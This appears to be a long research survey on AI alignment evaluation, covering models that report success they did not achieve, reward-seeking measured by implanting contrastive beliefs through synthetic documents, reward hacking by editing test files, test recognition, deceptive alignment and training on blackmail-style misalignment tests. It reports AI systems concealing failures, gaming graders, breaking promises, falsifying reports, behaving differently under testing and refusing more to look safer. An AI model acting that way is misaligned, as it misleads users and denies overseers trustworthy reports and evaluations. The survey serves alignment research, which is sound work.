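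That makes AI reviewers an unreliable remedy. According to Greenblatt, a separate copy of the model gives a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if the user tells it not to trust existing descriptions. But agents that launch their own reviewers sometimes instruct them in ways that lead to milder reviews, and some reviewers believed write-ups even when they were looking for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated could look better despite accomplishing less, so a reviewer's score was sometimes a poor guide to progress.

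Greenblatt thinks this happens because the models try to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Greenblatt doesn't think the models have a single coherent goal or intend to sabotage anyone's work. The behavior seems to come from a jumble of habits that earned good grades in training, with motivated reasoning contributing. On this view, the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

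Ronny Fernandez, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, sets out the underlying argument in a comment on the post. Training can favor one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On hard-to-check tasks the grader can't distinguish being successful from looking successful, so both get the same reward, and looking successful takes less effort. The argument depends on this difference in effort, because equal rewards alone would not favor either strategy. Greenblatt suggests that the difference could matter, for example, because training may reward finishing early or penalize long outputs, which would directly reward skipping the hardest part.

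A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some more controlled evidence for the mechanism. In the commenter's word game, a model must link words through common phrases, and a reward model judges how common the phrases are. Models learned to raise their scores by insisting that obscure phrases were very common. The game shows that training can produce this habit when a grader accepts what a model writes about its own work, but it doesn't show that such training caused the behavior Greenblatt saw.

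### How far the anecdotes go

The post is one experienced user's account. Greenblatt reports that models cheated in well over half of runs on some kinds of task, but gives no systematic counts. Greenblatt also acknowledges using models in unusual ways, on very hard problems and in long unsupervised runs. People who work closely with a model on ordinary software would probably see less of this. Opus 4.6 left large tasks unfinished less often than Opus 4.5, but Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its ability to handle longer texts, and the kind of work had changed at about the same time.

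Other users describe similar experiences in the comments. One says that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks working code and then, almost always without checking, says the test was already failing. Another commenter quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to help write a paper. Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because it looked too large, and then smoothed the curve. When Schwartz asked it to check for mistakes, it found none, which is a worrying exception to the pattern of admitting faults on request.

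The head of a software security company says that when an AI scanner finds no real vulnerability, it tends to report accurate but harmless facts about the code as if they were security problems. This resembles overjustification, since these reports serve to show that the scanner checked the code but waste the reader's time.

The main objection in the discussion comes from a commenter who works at an AI company and sometimes describes current models as fairly well aligned. The commenter accepts Greenblatt's particular claims but thinks they leave out how much worse things could have been. In the commenter's view, current models do not scheme against their developers or strategically cover up their mistakes, and they generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt largely agrees. Another commenter thinks Greenblatt is too generous in blaming half-conscious habits, because a model doing its best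 to earn whatever training rewarded would behave the same way.

Several people question whether these are failures of alignment at all. An agent may leave a job unfinished because it isn't trying or because it can't do it, and Greenblatt concedes that it is often hard to tell which. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the field, argues that inability could be the more serious danger when developers rely on AI systems for alignment research. People already notice when a model doesn't try hard, even on easy tasks. But an agent that tries its best on a problem beyond its ability might produce a solution that looks good both to people and to itself. That agent would count as aligned under a definition based on motives, but a definition based on outputs wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that only wanted to look successful, since the evaluator accepts the work of both.

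Customers will presumably push developers to fix some of this. Fernandez notes that the pressure is weakest where users can't point to what went wrong, but expects some even there, because people might notice that their projects turn out better with a different model. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year, for similar work with the models of that time, but thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

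### OpenAI's tests for unmentioned obstacles

Developers have begun to measure some of these omissions directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" in its section on deceptive interactions with users. The card for the next generation, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports mixed results. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A developer who averaged these results could miss the decline.

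OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This is good evidence that the models could often have reported the obstacles they omitted by default. It also means that the same model could meet an acceptance threshold in Codex and miss it in another company's product that lacks those instructions. And an instruction to mention obstacles doesn't change what training rewarded, so it may be less effective for problems it doesn't specifically mention.

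### Rewarding confessions separately

Another approach, which OpenAI has experimented with, is to train models to confess their faults under a separate reward. After doing the task, the model writes a second report about what it did wrong, and a grader rewards this report only for honesty. A confession doesn't lower the reward for the original work, so the model has less reason to conceal a failure.

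Greenblatt's experience gives some reason for optimism, since models that left problems out of their reports often admitted them when asked. But the confession grader is still an evaluator that has to judge whether a confession is honest. Suppose it gives 1 point to any confession it judges honest and 0 to the rest. If it would find a hidden fault on its own 25% of the time, a model that denies the fault scores 0.75 on average. If it can confirm the fault 90% of the time once the model has pointed it out, a model that confesses scores 0.9. Confessing scores higher even though the grader is poor at finding faults, because checking an admission such as "I never ran the third experiment" is easier than finding a hidden fault.

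The advantage disappears for faults that are hard to confirm even after someone points them out. For example, if a model chose a weak argument over a better one, the grader might find the problem unaided 5% of the time and believe an admission 50% of the time. Denial would then earn 0.95 points and confession 0.5, so the separate reward would train the model to deny the fault.

A grader that accepted every admission would avoid this, but a model with nothing to confess could then invent small faults without penalty. Users would have to search through these for serious faults, as they do with the security scanner's harmless findings. A model also cannot confess a mistake it has failed to recognize, which is an important limitation if motivated reasoning causes many of the omissions.

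The rewards may also be hard to keep separate outside a single training run. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that confesses to the fewest faults, that version may be the one that does the best work or the one that admits the least.

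## Models that pursue the grader's approval and models that do what is intended

Flattery, convincing mistakes and unreported failures are all flaws in an output, even if the evaluator misses them. It is harder to say what is wrong with a model whose outputs are all good. Suppose a model writes correct code, keeps its promises and admits its failures, but only because it predicts that the grader will reward this. A second model does the same things because its developers want it to. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically, so they have the same acceptance rate.

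In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the first model a reward-seeker. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misalignment. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has some idea of its grader and adapts its behavior to what it thinks will score well. The grader could be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches the model in use.

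A model can earn high rewards without being a reward-seeker. Training may have given it good coding habits, and it may never consider how anyone scores its code. A model can also seek reward only in some situations. For example, it may think about graders when a task resembles its training but not in ordinary conversation. The researchers therefore measure reward-seeking on a particular range of inputs.

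Simpler systems have also behaved as intended for the wrong reason. One was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers can tell these two behaviors apart by moving the coin. Similarly, to identify a reward-seeker, they need a case in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers intended.

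One such case involved a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model (a copy saved partway through training). A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues picked that example for illustration, but it was not an isolated case. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Since the actions were more common than the discussion, reading a model's written reasoning can't catch every case. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation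 of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. These findings show awareness of graders, which a model needs in order to seek reward but could also have without seeking reward.

### Approval as an end and as a means

A terminal reward-seeker pursues approval for its own sake, while an instrumental reward-seeker pursues it to protect some other goal, perhaps because its developers might retrain it if it scored badly. In the extreme case, known as deceptive alignment, a model behaves perfectly while its developers evaluate it and very differently once they deploy it.

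Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both instrumental and terminal reward-seekers, because both do what the grader rewards while oversight lasts. They would behave differently if the grader lost its power. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to please a grader that can no longer modify it or affect anything it cares about. A terminal reward-seeker would still want approval, but it is unclear what it would do without a grader. It might do whatever a good grader would have rewarded, or try to take control of the reward process.

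Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that even this division is too simple. A classic reward-seeker pursues a high reward on the current episode, meaning its current attempt at a task. Several related motivations are about as plausible but carry different risks. All of them could produce the same good outputs under supervision, so a model's acceptance rate wouldn't reveal which one it had.

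### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognize the obvious test for reward-seeking, which is to tell a model in its prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another, and see which it does. One model sided with the user because it predicted that graders would reward that choice, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the user. Another treated the stated grader preference as a possible trap.

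The researchers therefore changed what models believed before testing them. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as true. The model then has the claim as background knowledge, so the claim doesn't have to appear in the prompt, where it would look suspicious.

Most of the claims concerned harmless matters of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. A model that learns that graders reward comprehensions and begins to write more of them might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. This kind of inference caused problems in early experiments. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents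 in which EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions.

To rule this out, the researchers made each set of documents describe a conflict. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the grader gap as the difference between the two copies:

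$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

Here *f* is a feature such as using comprehensions, and each rate is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, that effect should appear in both copies and cancel out.

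Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents that described only what the grader and the other party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds when averaging across tasks, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 95% to 98%.

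The researchers checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. But on the other three kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. This may be more a fault of its training than of the measurement, because the original model already leaned toward the grader and this version had learned its role least well. Even so, changes in the gap seem more trustworthy than its absolute size.

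### What happened to o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, in both directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was in conflict with users, leadership or the law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. Training had made the model more responsive to the grader specifically rather than to authorities in general.

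Using the wrong kind of quotation mark harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty, while OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished at all costs.

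| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered what the grader would pass, and decided to make the promise and break it. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the earlier one in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

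Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks changed the late checkpoint's behavior little, because it had broken its promise almost as often before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. Its good behavior depended on what it had learned the grader rewards, though a developer might still be encouraged that it can behave so well.

At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest. The researchers suspect this is because both discuss honesty and promises at length. This side effect makes the individual rates hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the two copies differed so much more at the late checkpoint.

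### Models that had learned to cheat

Reward-hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit without considering its reward, and a reward-seeker might earn all its rewards honestly. But a model that hacks in varied and sophisticated ways is more likely to be thinking about what the grader checks.

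Redwood Research had trained two models to write code that passed automated tests, and both had learned to edit the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on short Python tasks that could be solved with either a comprehension or a loop. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b was more strongly inclined to reward-hack.

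The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than a particular trick. The large rise in gpt-oss-120b is for one style choice on one set of tasks, but the other two style choices showed the same trend there. Other results were mostly consistent with this, though some of Kimi's gaps in the promise test were smaller or negative. Kimi is also an awkward subject for documents about OpenAI's leadership, because OpenAI did not develop it.

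### How far the o3 result extends

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved. They also came from a single run. The gap rose clearly on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but it rose less, and sometimes not at all, on coding tasks combined with moral dilemmas and on longer programming exercises. The last two kinds of task might elicit less reward-seeking, or the models might not have recalled the documents while doing them.

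The documents could also bias the results if those about the grader were more believable than those about users. The gap would then favor the grader whatever the model's motives. But the researchers used the same documents at every checkpoint, so this wouldn't explain why the gap grew. They also examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither possibility adequately explained the growth.

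Finetuning also creates a new model. The researchers want to know how the original would behave if it held a different belief, so they have to assume that the documents changed little else. They did not check this by comparing the two models on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent attempt to repeat the result using checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The attempt found no effect. OLMo 3's training might not have produced reward-seeking, or the method might have needed further adjustment. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively before they got reliable results, and they had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous for this reason. There is good evidence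 that reinforcement learning made one model more reward-seeking, but much less evidence about how often this happens.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody means to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

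$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

For a language model, *z* could be 1 if an output involves reasoning about the grader and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability before rescaling. The trait spreads when outputs that have it get above-average weights, as in Shapira and colleagues' theorem about agreement with false beliefs. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

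A small flaw in the grader could be enough for training to favor reward-seeking over doing what the developers intend. Suppose the grader rewards what the developers want on 98% of tasks and something else on the other 2%. A reward-seeking approach earns 1 on every task, while an approach that follows the developers' intentions earns 0.98 on average. If each round of training multiplies the weight of each approach by its average reward, reward-seeking that starts in 1% of attempts will account for half of them after about 227 rounds. With a flawless grader, both approaches would earn the same reward, so reward-seeking would stay at 1%.

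The variety of tasks may also matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training will favor strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

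Suppose, for example, that a model makes 10,000 attempts in training. If they cover 10 kinds of task, it gets 1,000 attempts at each and can learn habits suited to that kind. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each, which may be too few to learn any special habit. But working out what the grader will check could help on all 10,000 attempts, so the model gets the same amount of practice at this however many kinds of task there are.

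Developers usually correct a system that has learned the wrong lesson by varying its training. Putting the coin in different places, for example, would teach the video-game system to stop running to the right regardless of where the coin is. But varying the grader would not correct a competent reward-seeker, because it would adjust to each new grader.

However, doing what the developers intend also works across environments, so variety might strengthen good intentions as much as reward-seeking, unless the grader rewards the wrong thing in some tasks. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

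### Tests that a model can recognize

A developer might hope to rule out reward-seeking by testing more outputs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that under certain conditions this can't work. The theorem concerns a model's underlying disposition, which determines how it would behave in every possible interaction. It makes three assumptions:

1. The test covers only a finite set of the possible interactions.
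2. A model's disposition can make its behavior depend on signs that someone is testing it.
3. At least two different dispositions lead to the same behavior throughout the test and to different behavior elsewhere.

If these hold, no result of the test can distinguish the two dispositions in the third assumption. The probability of a transcript depends on the evaluator's messages, the signs of testing that the model sees and the model's replies to both, all of which are the same under either disposition. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both, as does any score calculated from the transcripts, so repeating the test wouldn't help.

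Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem using agents that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. The test has 1,000 layouts, all with guardrails on the bridge. One agent avoids the lava in any layout. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes a safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails but a risky shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. All three can pass the test, so passing doesn't show whether an agent is safe, fragile like the second, or pursuing a different goal like the third.

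Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, not universal. Its conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating it. Whether training produces models with such dispositions is an empirical question. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely it is that a model that passes has the worse disposition. Knowing how developers trained the model, or what happens inside it, could make one disposition much more plausible than the other.

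Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in testing and in use. Let *V* be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of responses. Let *I* be the mutual information between the setting and what the model observes, which measures how much its observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If testing and use are equally likely, then

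$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

Suppose the only clue lets the model guess correctly 60% of the time whether it is being tested. Then *I* is about 0.02 in natural units, and the probability of any kind of response can differ by at most about 20 percentage points between tests and ordinary use. If the clue is perfect, the formula sets no limit. Making tests harder to recognize therefore makes their results more informative about ordinary use, though a difference of 20 points could still include many serious failures.

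### Actual and counterfactual outputs

Someone who wants to define alignment by behavior can reasonably reply that Højmark and colleagues' test is itself behavioral. They changed their models' beliefs by training them on documents, but they then counted list comprehensions and broken promises, and did not need to look inside the models for motives. If outputs can separate a reward-seeker from a model that does what its developers intend, then the two differ in behavior.

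The difference lies in counterfactual outputs, the ones a model would produce if it believed something else or if nobody were supervising it. The definition that fails is one limited to the actual outputs that an evaluator sees. A broader output-based definition could include the others. Let *S*ᵦ be the system *S* with belief *b* about what its grader rewards, where *b* may also be the belief that there is no grader. Then *S* is aligned relative to an evaluator *E*, an input distribution *D*, a threshold *t* and a range of beliefs *B* if

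$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,E(x, S_b(x)) = 1\,\right] \ge t \quad \text{for every } b \text{ in } B$$

The promise test results show how much this matters. Suppose the evaluator accepts an output if the model keeps its promise, whatever the model believes about the grader.

| Checkpoint | Accepted when the model believed the grader rewards honesty | Accepted when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Lower of the two |
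|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| Late | 91% | 13% | 13% |

If both checkpoints believe that the grader rewards honesty, the late one looks better, and only it meets a 90% threshold. Under the broader definition, neither meets the threshold, and the late checkpoint looks much worse. The broader definition is also less self-certifying, because even if training gets a model's outputs accepted given its current beliefs, they might not be acceptable if its beliefs were different. A developer could also train on the counterfactual cases, but it would then be unclear what passing them showed.

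The broader definition needs a sensible choice of *B*. A well-meaning model might follow a grader's preferences because it takes them as evidence of what users want, which should not count against it. Højmark and colleagues' contrastive documents avoid this problem by telling the model separately what the other party wants. Exposing an instrumental reward-seeker might also require varying what the model believes about the grader's power over it. Such a model, if it expected its developers to retrain it for bad behavior, could act well whatever it believed about the grader's coding preferences.

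Santos-Grueiro's theorem still applies, because any test of counterfactual outputs is also finite. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a more capable model might realize researchers had implanted a belief and hide how it would otherwise act. But the theorem limits what an evaluator can learn from a test, not what alignment can be. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model could likewise be disposed to break its promises in situations no evaluator ever creates.

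Much of the appeal of output-based definitions was that outputs are easy to check, and this reply makes alignment harder to check. An outsider can read a model's answers, but to give it new beliefs they must be able to retrain it, and then they have to trust that the retrained copy still represents the original. The broader definition is also closer to Christiano's, because a model that does what its developers want, whatever it believes its grader rewards, behaves much like one that is trying to do what they want. The two definitions can still differ on honest mistakes, such as buying apples for an operator who prefers oranges.

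## What a passed alignment test shows when the model was trained on it

A developer can train a model on almost any alignment test, including one that varies what the model believes about its grader. The model may then pass even if the training did not improve its behavior outside the test. A pass is evidence of alignment only to the extent that an aligned model is more likely to pass than a misaligned one.

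### The strength of a pass

Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a model is aligned once it has passed:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

The likelihood ratio is the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. Suppose a developer initially gives a model a 50% chance of being aligned. If aligned models pass 95% of the time and misaligned ones 20%, the ratio is 4.75, and a pass raises the probability of alignment to 83%. If training on the test moves those pass rates to 99% and 95%, the ratio falls to 1.04, and a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

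| | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance of alignment after a pass | Chance of alignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the test | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Training on the test | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |

A failure would still be bad news after such training, but few models of either kind would fail.

The training might also have made the model aligned. If it did this for 30 of every 50 misaligned models, a pass would raise the probability that a model is aligned only from 80% to 81%. The developer could reasonably be confident, but that confidence would come from knowing what the training does, which the test can no longer show.

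This reasoning requires "aligned" to mean something other than passing the test. If passing is what makes a model aligned, then all aligned models pass and no misaligned ones do, so a pass proves alignment however the developer trained the model. If alignment is instead defined by an acceptance rate over the inputs in *D*, a pass leaves a little doubt, because the test samples only some of those inputs and a model could pass by luck. But a larger sample would remove that doubt, even if the developer had trained the model for the same evaluator's approval.

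The separate notion of alignment could be acceptable behavior in situations unlike the test, without reference to motives. A developer can check for this with a held-out evaluation, meaning that neither the evaluation nor close copies of it were used in training.

Models trained to pass the same test can still behave differently outside it, as an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers gave two copies of a small Llama model different documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese, so a test about cheese would be a poor way to tell them apart. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion,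 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics.

### Precedents in hiring and education

Psychologists call one version of this problem criterion contamination. A company might check a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with a criterion, such as the ratings their supervisors give them a year later. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may rate high scorers more generously. Scores and ratings will then agree even if the test doesn't predict how well people work. The usual remedy is to keep the scores from the supervisors.

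An alignment test of a self-certifying model is completely contaminated, because the approval that guided the model's training is also the criterion for judging it. The clicks in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update were partly contaminated in the same way.

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what students know. It can happen without cheating. An exam can cover only a sample of a subject, and teachers under pressure to raise scores may spend more time on the topics and question formats that usually come up. The sample then stops representing the rest of the subject.

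Education researchers measure inflation by comparing results on the taught test with results on an audit test, which covers the same subject but which teachers have no reason to prepare students for. If scores rise by 20 points on the taught test and by 5 on an audit test with the same scale, about three quarters of the gain is inflation. Researchers have found US states where scores rose much faster on the high-stakes state exam than on a low-stakes national one.

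In machine learning, "contamination" usually means that test questions have leaked into the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and argues that Goodhart's law affects benchmark scores as well as training rewards. It cautions that a suspicious pattern of scores doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

A test can also become less informative without any leak. One analysis in the review found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning the best models scored too close together for small differences to mean much. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old.

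### Anthropic's experiment with a taught test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with AI models. Its taught test measured agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. The score was an average over three fictional scenarios in which the model had an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

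The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehavior only to 15%. The results were worse when they selected responses with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training. They think that model was poor at judging appropriate behavior in these situations.

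They then improved the responses by giving the assistant extra instructions while it generated them, for example to be transparent and leave final decisions to people. They removed those instructions before training. The new responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, while the old ones had often rejected it without explanation. The best version reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

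| Training data | Amount | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good choices with better reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test brought near-complete success on the test itself. It did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated audits, which cover a wider range of bad behavior, so most of the gain was what education researchers call score inflation.

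In the advice data, by contrast, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant what to do. The assistant never faced the dilemma itself and had no actions to take. Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, misbehavior on the test was 19%, so the quality of the replies mattered a lot.

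Three million tokens of this advice produced the same gain as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment than the models trained on either amount of test-like data. So two models could both score about 1% on the test and behave differently elsewhere. The score is better evidence of alignment for the advice-trained model, because its training gave it less opportunity to learn the test without learning anything more general.

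Kutasov and colleagues report a similar contrast between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

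Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train on a test for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), because passing the test is then close to all the developer wanted. But they regard blackmail in the test scenarios as a symptom of a much broader failure. Training on those scenarios removes the symptom, which makes the broader failure harder to notice.

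Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. None of the stories targeted blackmail, yet the combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the audits cover a limited range of failures, and Anthropic wrote both the audits and much of the training data, so both may omit some of the same failures. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a score of zero on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

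Li and colleagues found larger effects when they trained two Qwen models on documents explaining the reasons behind a set of rules before training them on examples. On a test like Anthropic's, misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning left misbehavior at 48% and 14%.

The training differed from the test more in form than in subject. The training examples were single replies in conversation, while in the test an agent read company email and discovered that it might be replaced. But the rules covered fear of termination and the idea that the ends justify the means, which are the temptations in the test. With enough examples, one Qwen model approached zero misbehavior with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show which training was better.

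### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behavior can spread more widely. They generated conversations that were each designed to call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the trait. They also trained a comparison model on only the usual data, using the same amount of computing power.

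On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The researchers also ran 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations built independently of the training data. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers separated training from testing more sharply by training the model only on health conversations and testing it on other subjects. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for avoiding reward-hacking rose from 14% to 40%, which overlapping subject matter can't explain.

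The reward mattered more than the conversations. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly when the researchers rewarded the traits, but none did when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. Ordinary training for approval rewards something closer to general helpfulness, so this is some evidence that such training doesn't also improve the other traits.

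A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. On the alignment tests, the trained model refused in 23.9% of cases and the comparison model in 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But among cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

They also considered whether the model had merely learned to recognize tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on real conversations with users, and the trained model did better on 14 of those, by an average of 3.6 points. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to artificial tests. But the gain is well below the average across all 53 evaluations, and further below the 20-point gain on conversations like the training data. The evaluations use different scales, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the difference resembles the gap between a taught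 test and an audit test.

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may not be fully independent of the training, since honesty could matter in a test of reward-hacking as well as in a conversation about medicine. They see this overlap as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie many kinds of aligned behavior. If so, models that score high on one test should tend to score high on others. Across OpenAI's models, however, the average correlation between alignment evaluations was only 0.11. This was clearly above chance, but developers could usually predict little about how models ranked on one test from how they ranked on another.

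### How long a held-out test stays independent

A developer can weaken a held-out test without training any model on it. If the developer repeats the same training process several times and keeps the first model that passes, a pass is still worth what it was before, 83% in the earlier example. Choosing between training methods is more dangerous. Suppose that aligned models always pass 95% of the time, and the developer compares three methods:

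| Method | Models that are aligned | Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 57.5% | 83% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 87.5% | 54% |

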